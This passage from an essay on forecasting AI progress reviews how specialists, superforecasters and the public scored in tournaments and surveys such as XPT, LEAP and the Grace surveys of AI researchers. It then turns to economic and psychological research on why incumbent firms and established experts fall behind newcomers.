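The milestones also differed in how reliable a system had to be. Beating Lee Sedol required a program to be very good most of the time. Replacing a radiologist or a driver requires it to avoid rare disasters, and the last few failures are the hardest to find because they rarely occur in the training data. Schultz and colleagues had made the same point about extreme rain. An entrant that shows a car driving well for an hour has passed the easy part of the test, but it is easy to conclude from the demonstration that most of the work is done.

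The newcomers' forecasts were the ones to discount in self-driving cars, cancer care and drugs, and in Hinton's advice on radiology. General Motors gave its 2019 date to investors and IBM was selling a product, so both had reason to sound confident, but so did the companies whose forecasts turned out to be right. Hassabis was nearly right about the date for a Millennium problem but wrong about the date for his own company's drugs, even though he controlled that work and knew the plans.

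## Surveys and tournaments: how specialists' forecasts scored

Surveys and tournaments give a fairer picture than case histories of how often specialists' forecasts are wrong and in which direction, because they record every answer to a set list of questions instead of starting from milestones that became famous.

Scoring forecasts too soon can still mislead. Suppose a researcher predicts in 2022 that AI will reach a milestone in 2030. If AI reaches it in 2024, the date was clearly too late, but if the date was too early, that won't be clear until 2030 has passed. Grading long-range forecasts after a year or two will therefore turn up mostly dates that were too late, even among forecasters with no bias. A question with a deadline, such as the best score on a test by the end of a given year, avoids this problem because it can be scored on that date whatever AI has achieved.

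### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. They forecast in four stages and could change their answers after hearing other people's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due.

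Besides the olympiad gold medal, the AI questions covered scores on three tests: MATH (problems from contests for strong high-school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
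| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The first three rows probably show the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% on them. The experts were close to 50% on QuALITY and too cautious on the other two. The superforecasters were too cautious on all three, and in every row they gave the real result less than half the probability the experts gave it.

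This result is some evidence against the idea that insiders are the worst judges of their own field. The AI specialists knew the most about what language models could not yet do, yet they were less surprised than generalists chosen for their accuracy. These specialists may not be typical, though, because a tournament about existential risk probably attracted specialists who already took fast progress seriously.

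The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts were also further off on carbon capture. They had expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six of these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

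The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so taking part in such a tournament, or being the sort of person who does, mattered far more than the type of expertise.

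### What forecasters learned from a surprise

An earlier contest covered two of the same tests, MATH and MMLU. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran it in mid-2021 with superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. The best model had solved about 7% of MATH when the test appeared in January 2021. The superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the score was 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the score reached 68%.

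Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. The AI researchers who created MATH had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and had concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Like the Rosetta measurements in protein folding, their trend described the methods of the time.

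A year later Steinhardt forecast the scores for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of his range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers in general had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The AI specialists seem to have learned faster from the same surprise, though two tests are little to go on.

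### What forecasters assumed about budgets

One XPT question directly measured an assumption about resources, the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Both groups expected it to be only about $100 million to $180 million in 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure. That spending covered much more than one training run, but less than two days of it would pay for the most expensive run that either group forecast for 2030.

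*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the forecasters' assumptions with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The last column shows the total growth over eight years at each rate.

| Source | Yearly growth in training spending | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6–11% | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Experts | 6–20% | 1.6- to 4-fold |
| Epoch AI | 34–91% | 10- to 180-fold |

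The experts in this table include people from outside AI. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI did. The superforecasters' range implies a tenfold gain in efficiency every 5 to 11 years, while Epoch AI's range implies the same gain every 1.5 to 5 years.

Some teams justified their low forecasts by arguing that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after the discussion, which made them less accurate on this question.

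Under the waiting-time formula, a budget 50 times larger than the forecaster assumed brings the date forward by 5.6 years if the field's resources double every year. The training-cost forecasts are the clearest tournament evidence that forecasters give too little weight to money, and both groups made this mistake.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Grace and several groups of colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They asked about specific tasks, and also when machines would outdo people at every task and at every job.

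| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

When Alexander graded the 2016 task dates in 2023, he could only count tasks that somebody had done. The survey had asked when tasks would be feasible, so some of the six dates he marked as too early may have been for tasks that were feasible but untried. The six tasks whose dates he marked as too late, including writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech, all had a median date of 2026, but AI could do them in 2021 or 2022. Planned Obsolescence notes that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Companies were investing heavily in language models in those years, which may be part of the reason.

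The forecasts for mathematics were off by much more. The 2016 respondents gave 2066 as the year AI would prove new theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals, and the 2022 respondents gave 2037. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof met that standard in September 2026, so the forecasts, made by people outside mathematics, were 40 and 11 years too late.

Many of the answers look like guesses of a round number of years. Of the 32 median dates in 2016, 15 were exactly ten years away, and half of the median dates in 2022 were exactly five years away. The typical date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about half as far as it would have if forecasters had always given the same number of years. Alexander thinks this habit may partly explain the good 2016 score. For a school history essay, a stock answer of seven years was right in 2016 but would have been six years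 too late in 2022.

A 2023 assessment graded the 2022 survey harshly because nine milestones had arrived sooner than forecast and none later. But the earliest median forecast was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early. Stronger evidence against the forecasts is that eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, reached five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Because one system reached all five, they are not independent surprises.

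Some of the researchers' errors were about what AI could already do. AI had reached at least three of the other milestones before the survey began, including poker at the level of a World Series champion, which a program achieved in 2019 and the researchers dated to 2027. Each respondent answered questions on only four tasks, which might be far from their own work. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people.

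Specialists' forecasts changed quickly after ChatGPT's release. The year by which they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task had moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 21 of 32 individual tasks also moved earlier, while 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, 15 still had later dates than in 2016.

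Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The most common prediction among both experts and non-experts was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

### Biologists and a virology test

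FRI's study of biological risk is closer to the case of the Go programmers than these surveys are, because it asked specialists outside AI what AI would do in their own field. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030.

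The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that AI reached some of the thresholds less than a year after the survey, though respondents had expected this to take more than five years. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

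A second biology study found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on the kind of laboratory tasks needed to rebuild a virus. Half the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025. The table shows the share of novices the forecasters expected to complete all three main tasks.

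| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Everyone expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they misjudged how well beginners would manage without AI. They may have done so because the work had become easy for them. They expected AI to add 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

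The two studies are consistent if we distinguish written tests from laboratory work. A model could answer questions about experiments sooner than biologists forecast, but its answers helped beginners carry out the experiments less than biologists expected.

### The monthly panel

LEAP, the panel whose forecast for the Millennium problems came a year before the first solution, should eventually provide better evidence than any of these studies. FRI started it in June 2025 and planned to survey its members monthly for several years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists give ranges as well as single figures, explain their reasoning, and sometimes answer the same question again.

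Different kinds of experts make similar forecasts. FRI compared their forecasts in 408 pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters agreed with the experts on 69% of questions, expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The large disagreements are between individual experts. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

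In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so solving four more problems was enough to reach the 2030 forecast.

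The other forecast concerned the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long the same work takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a version of Anthropic's Mythos.

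The experts' next forecast fits badly with this one. They expected the figure to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, then gave a 50% chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. Each rise is a little more than a doubling, but the second would take three or four years. A slowdown is possible, but the experts' forecasts imply a sharp one that begins almost at once. The superforecasters predicted 8 hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

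#### Dates for general AI

The same survey asked panellists when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. LEAP defined AGI as a system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, the two answers give only a 40% chance by 2050, though that date is often quoted alone. The superforecasters' corresponding date was 2047.

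The question also depends on when the panellists will agree, which could be later than the event itself. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* similarly objected that answers to the panel's scenario questions may not be probabilities, because the questions ask people to predict what share of panellists will choose each scenario.

Experts and superforecasters are slowly raising their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8, the experts who answered twice moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

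#### Superforecasters as insiders

LEAP panellists forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a set of superforecasters' predictions from 2024. The superforecasters on the panel, whose own skill was at stake, gave the earliest date, 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. Many of the superforecasters added, however, that the result would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes their objections that much of the test consists of data-heavy questions on weather, sport and finance, and that one AI system will pass by luck if enough are entered. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in those objections.

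By July 2026 the best AI systems were probably level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system also ranked first on questions from prediction markets, which depend less on looking up data. AI has not yet beaten superforecasters, and the human baseline is two years old, but a forecast that it will do so in 2028 now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

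### Forecasts for a single year

The most accurate forecasts came from people who expected fast progress and were forecasting only one year ahead. At the start of 2025, 421 readers of a newsletter and social media accounts about AI filled in a survey by the AI Digest. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened. The last column shows how much of the actual gain the median forecaster had expected.

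| Test | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

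Some respondents answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised some of the starting scores, which made their task easier. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

The same people forecast less accurately on questions outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated two- or threefold yearly growth, when it was really about 4.8-fold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

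### Trends as a rival forecaster

Individual forecasters in the XPT did not beat trend extrapolation, or even the simpler rule of assuming nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat extrapolation.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI is harder to extrapolate because the forecaster has to choose which trend to continue. Steady growth in model size suggested that MATH scores would rise slowly, and past revenue growth suggested a figure well below the real one. Continuing a trend avoids the mistake of ignoring it, as some forecasters did with Cybench, but it still assumes that methods and budgets will follow their past pattern.

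Exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that multiplies by a similar factor each year, is a second possible explanation. It may have contributed to the low forecasts of training costs, but the XPT teams also gave reasons to think that the growth would stop. Their mistakes about which growth would continue went in both directions, since they expected carbon capture to grow many times faster than it did.

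Research outside AI has found similar limits on expertise. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of experts' political and economic forecasts over one to five years. The experts did better than random guessing but struggled to beat specialists from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, practised amateurs on Metaculus appear to have outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several questions, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* Weather forecasters, by contrast, are well calibrated, and the same article links calibration to how often people learn whether they were right. Few AI researchers, and probably fewer biologists, have their forecasts scored.

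### How large the error is, and whose

On questions with deadlines, most groups underestimated AI's test scores, by widely varying amounts. In 2021, the Hypermind superforecasters predicted 14% of the gain that AI went on to make on MATH and 54% of its gain on MMLU. In 2025, the AI Digest's respondents predicted between 57% and 127% of the gain on five tests, and their forecasts for three of the tests were not clearly too high or too low. These respondents had chosen to follow AI closely, so their success does not mean that specialists in general have improved. The LEAP experts' results on coding suggest that they have not.

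Longer-range forecasts have missed by more. For milestones that AI has already reached, the forecast dates were typically four to ten years too late, and in mathematics up to 40. These figures overstate the usual error, because forecasts that are too early take longer to prove wrong. Forecasts of real-world effects have not erred consistently in one direction. Forecasters were too optimistic about carbon capture, hydrogen and help for novices in the laboratory, and too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

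In 2021 the superforecasters missed by less on MATH than Steinhardt, the only AI specialist whose forecast from that year is known. In 2022 generalists were clearly worse than AI specialists at forecasting results on AI tests. The difference has since shrunk, and in 2026 the superforecasters gave earlier dates than LEAP's experts for both 8-hour tasks and AGI. Biologists are the only specialists outside AI whose forecasts about work in their own field have been scored. Their forecasts for the virology test were far too late, but so were those of the generalists in the same study, so it is no evidence that specialists are more prone to this error than anyone else.

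## Research on incumbents and entrants

Researchers have checked the accuracy of few forecasts by specialists outside AI, but economists and management scholars have spent decades studying how established firms and scientists respond to new technology. Nearly all of their studies measure who invested or succeeded, not whose forecasts were accurate. An engineer may correctly predict when a product will arrive even though her employer decides not to build it. The studies are therefore better evidence of why insiders fall behind than of how inaccurate their forecasts are.

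### Why established firms fall behind

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described what economists now call the replacement effect. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from a product. Replacing it with a better one that earns $150 million would add only $50 million a year to the firm's profit. A newcomer with no existing sales to lose might make $110 million a year from the better product. If development costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer will go ahead.

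The calculation changes if the established firm expects the newcomer to enter. Suppose entry would cut the established firm's profit to $10 million. It is then choosing between $10 million and $150 million, so it has more at stake than the newcomer and should move first. Economists call this motive pre-emption. An insider at a firm that expects no rival may know that a product is feasible in two years and still forecast ten years, because she knows her employer's plans.

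Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed a different explanation in 1986, that established firms do well when a new technology builds on their skills and badly when it makes those skills worthless. An engineer who had spent years tuning the separate parts of a phrase-based translation program knew many real difficulties, but most of them did not arise in a single neural network. Such a specialist can describe the old method's obstacles accurately and still forecast a date that is far too late.

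Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark showed in 1990 that much smaller changes could cost a leading firm its position. They studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that line up a circuit pattern with a silicon wafer so that it can be printed with light. New generations of aligner used much the same parts but changed how the parts worked together. The leading firms had organised their departments and habits around the old arrangement, so they overlooked information that did not fit it. Insiders who recognise every part of a new AI system may likewise conclude that little has changed. For example, tree search and move-predicting networks both existed before DeepMind combined them in AlphaGo.

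The best-known account is Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which examines the makers of hard disk drives. Disk drives were useful to study because their generations changed faster than those of most industries. Over about two decades, the standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5. Christensen argued that the leading firms failed because they listened to their best customers, who wanted better versions of what they already had. Newcomers sold simpler and cheaper products to other buyers, then improved them until the leaders' customers wanted them too.

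On this account, insiders err by judging a new technology by its current performance on the old measure. A new method can start out worse than the old one but improve faster, as neural translation did.

### Who introduced radical products

These accounts grew out of a few industries, and most studies of several products had picked whichever were convenient. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tried to count more systematically. They listed the 93 most significant innovations since 1850 in 49 kinds of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They found reliable records for 64. Three experts rated how new each one's technology was and how much more it offered customers, and 53 qualified as radical. Chandy and Tellis counted the first firm to sell each radical innovation as an incumbent if it had been selling the previous generation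 of product.

| Radical innovations | Number | From newcomers | From incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 53% | 47% |
| Before the Second World War | 30 | 73% | 27% |
| After it | 23 | 26% | 74% |
| By American firms | 33 | 55% | 45% |
| By firms elsewhere | 20 | 50% | 50% |

(The paper gives percentages; the numbers for each period follow from them.)

Incumbents were at a disadvantage before the war but had an advantage after it. Chandy and Tellis had also expected newcomers to do better in the United States, where venture capital is easier to find, but the difference between countries was too small to be meaningful. The post-war figure is based on only 23 products. If newcomers and incumbents had been equally likely to come first, a split at least that uneven would have happened about 3% of the time.

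The count also favours incumbents by crediting the first firm to sell a product, whoever invented it. But Chandy and Tellis point out that incumbents often wait for someone else to launch and then follow quickly. The count leaves out these followers, so it may also be unfair to incumbents. The sample contains no radical ideas that failed, because Chandy and Tellis chose products that had sold in large numbers.

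Firms with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42% of the radical innovations but never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers. Chandy and Tellis take this as a sign of large firms' strength. A fairer comparison would adjust for research spending or number of employees, since a firm of 2,500 people has many more chances to invent something than a firm of ten.

Small and medium-sized newcomers accounted for 42% of the radical innovations and large newcomers for only 11%, or six products. Thus most research on incumbents is about how a small newcomer can beat a rich firm. In Go and protein structure, the newcomer was rich and the incumbents were academics and hobby programmers with no profitable product to protect, so the replacement effect can hardly explain why they fell behind. The finding that resources help does apply to AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to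 Succeed with Radical Innovation*, research by J.P. Eggers of New York University also finds that incumbents are more likely than smaller firms to pursue new technologies, and more likely to succeed.

Firms in the same industry with the same information can behave very differently. Hattori-Seiko and one Swiss firm were both leading makers of mechanical watches, so the replacement effect gave both a reason to wait before selling quartz watches. Hattori-Seiko sold the first one in 1969, after setting two of its own divisions to compete on the design. The Swiss firm did not sell them until much later, when it had already lost much of its market.

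### Christensen's examples, checked by experts

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh re-examined the 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used as examples in two books. They surveyed and interviewed 79 experts, at least one for each case. They asked about four conditions that Christensen's theory requires, but did not mention the theory until the end of each conversation. According to the education blog e-Literate, 58% of the experts were academics.

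| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements had gone beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Even if the four conditions were unrelated, four or five of the 77 cases would have met all of them by chance. Seven did, which is not much better, even though Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases to illustrate the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that the test takes a "very literal view" of the theory. The objection is fair for the second condition, which is the hardest to judge. When asked whether surgery had gone beyond what patients needed before keyhole methods arrived, one doctor wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

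The third condition matters more for forecasts. In 30 cases the experts thought the incumbents could not have responded at all. American law schools, for example, would lose their accreditation if they taught too many hours online. A dean could have forecast the growth of online courses perfectly and still not have offered them.

King and Baatartogtokh also suggest that in at least 30% of the cases newcomers won because there were so many of them. Suppose five established firms each have a 10% chance of finding a successful design, a hundred newcomers each have a 1% chance, and the attempts are independent. On average, the newcomers would produce twice as many successes as the established firms. An insider who knows only the established firms would put the chance that somebody succeeds at 41%, but counting the newcomers raises it to 78%. Insiders can therefore be right about every firm they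 know and still forecast too late a date.

### What held back the disk-drive makers

Christensen's theory began with the disk drive industry, which has detailed records. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) used them to measure how much of the incumbents' delay came from fear of losing their own sales. According to an earlier draft (Igami, 2013), only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size of disk, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

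Nobody can observe what a firm would have done without that fear, so Igami built a mathematical model of the industry during the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He used sales and prices to estimate how readily buyers switched from the old size to the new, and used that to estimate firms' profits with different numbers of competitors. Then he looked for the launch costs that would make the firms' actual decisions sensible. He ran the model again with incumbents that ignored the effect of a new drive on sales of their old ones.

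Incumbents' fear of losing sales of their old drives explained at least 57% of the gap between them and newcomers in launching new ones. An earlier draft put the figure at 51%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the details of the model. Incumbents could launch a new drive more cheaply than newcomers and had strong reasons to move first, contrary to the many accounts that assume they were clumsy. They held back because they were already making money from the old drive.

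The model in the draft assumes that firms form correct expectations, on average, of how the market will develop, so the result cannot show whether they foresaw the change. That assumption is reasonable for disk drives, where, as Igami notes, companies widely shared a plan of future sizes and standards, and the open question was who would bring them to market and when. It would be a poor one for Go in 2014, when no such plan existed and few Go programmers knew what DeepMind was doing.

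### Outsiders in science

A scientific field can discourage newcomers even though scientists have no sales to protect. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

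After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the additional papers had made up for the co-authors' decline. Most of them came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's direct competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on different earlier research, and their work was unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the 1% most cited in their year rose by about 38%.

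The stars had seldom used formal power to keep others out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and three edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the common belief that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than younger ones.

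So a field's recent pace depends partly on who has chosen to work in it. People who could speed it up may be working in other fields, and specialists who extrapolate from their own field's progress will not count them. But the effect is modest. Even if a milestone depended only on the most-cited kind of paper, producing such papers 38% faster would shorten a ten-year wait to a little over seven years. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, for example to pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

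InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems with cash prizes, allows a more direct comparison of insiders and outsiders. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 problems, most of which the companies' own laboratories had already failed to solve. About 240 people looked at the details of a typical problem, and ten sent in a solution. Participants solved 49 of the problems (30%). In one case, neither a company's own scientists nor outside specialists could explain an abnormality in a research programme. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally have worked on toxicology, explained it with methods common in her field.

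Jeppesen and Lakhani asked solvers how far each problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This is weak evidence that outsiders do better, because the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero and rests on 320 people, of whom 39 had won. If the estimate is right, someone at the far end of the scale had odds only about a fifth better than someone at the near end. Winners had also worked longer on their solutions, about 112 hours on average compared with about 33 for the others.

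The companies' own chemists had also probably solved the problems that standard chemistry could solve. The problems posted were therefore ones on which the usual approach had failed and a different one had the best chance. People also chose which problems to attempt, so a physicist who saw no way to apply physics to a problem would not appear in the data. The study shows that outsiders can help with a problem that specialists have failed to solve, but not that outsiders are better in general or that either group can predict when a solution will come.

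### Known solutions that hide better ones

Psychologists have tested more directly whether knowledge can stop people from seeing an answer. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. With jugs holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that needed this method, many people kept using it on problems with a much simpler solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

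Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players positions with both a familiar winning idea and a better but less familiar one. When the familiar idea was on the board, experts did only as well as players three standard deviations weaker, a gap at which the stronger player normally wins nearly every game. But the effect was smaller in stronger players, so more knowledge offered some protection.

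Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eye movements and found that the familiar idea drew attention towards the parts of the board that supported it. Experts missed better moves when the familiar one worked reasonably well, but all of them avoided it when it was a blunder, as did most of the novices.

If the same holds for research, a specialist's blind spot should be largest when the field's current method is still making progress. The Go programmers' random playouts fit this description, since they had brought large gains after 2006 and programs using them beat professionals who gave them a head start. But forecasting a milestone is a different task from solving a chess problem, which takes minutes and has a better answer already on the board. The specialist has to judge whether an answer that nobody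 has found will turn up within a certain number of years.

### Failing to foresee and failing to invest

A specialist may forecast too late a date because she cannot imagine the result. Another may see that the result is possible but forecast a late date because her employer has no reason to pursue it or her laboratory cannot afford to. If a newcomer succeeds sooner, both forecasts look wrong, but only the first specialist misjudged the technology.

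The meatpackers Swift and Armour, two of the companies in King and Baatartogtokh's cases, dismissed boxed beef, which reached shops already cut up, because they had tried frozen beef themselves and failed. They treated their own failure as evidence against the whole idea. A historian of the industry told the researchers that the companies later "slapped their foreheads". AlQuraishi's forecast for protein structure is also relevant, since he already knew that DeepMind had entered the field.

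The drug companies' leaving structure prediction to DeepMind looks more like a failure to invest, because better predictions would have saved them little. Incumbents can also respond without building the technology themselves. Disney worked with the computer-animation company Pixar and eventually bought it. A forecaster who looked only at Disney's own animation studio would have thought the company had missed the change to computer animation.

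An incumbent's response to a newcomer's success can help explain why it didn't act first. ECMWF was running its own AI weather model within a year of GraphCast, so it evidently had the skills and money but had lacked confidence that the method would work or a reason to try it sooner. An incumbent that still does nothing once everyone can see the result probably lacks the motive or the means. But this evidence comes too late to help with the forecast.

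This research contains little direct evidence about the accuracy of forecasts, and the few examples are mixed. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged Britain's 1714 prize for finding longitude at sea, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with a clock. The story is famous partly because an obscure craftsman proved Newton wrong.

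King and Baatartogtokh's article also describes a less famous case in which an insider was right. Christensen and a colleague, Joseph Bower, warned that disk-drive companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives, as they had earlier ignored other new sizes. Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more, and the larger sizes that Marks had defended dominated the market. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor also predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. But radiation imaging improved faster, and ultrasound remained a specialised tool. Critics of the theory selected both examples, so the examples can't show how often it misleads, but in the disk-drive case an insider who knew the technology made a better forecast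 than the one based on a general rule about incumbents.

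## How far to discount an insider's forecast

A forecaster's reputation is a poor guide to whether their predicted date is reliable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compare two early cases. In 1955 four leading computing experts proposed that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Their forecast was badly wrong despite a careful plan. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by every reasonable measure, the 1955 proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's prediction. They also cite research in which experts forecast better by using a simple model they had designed than by judging directly.

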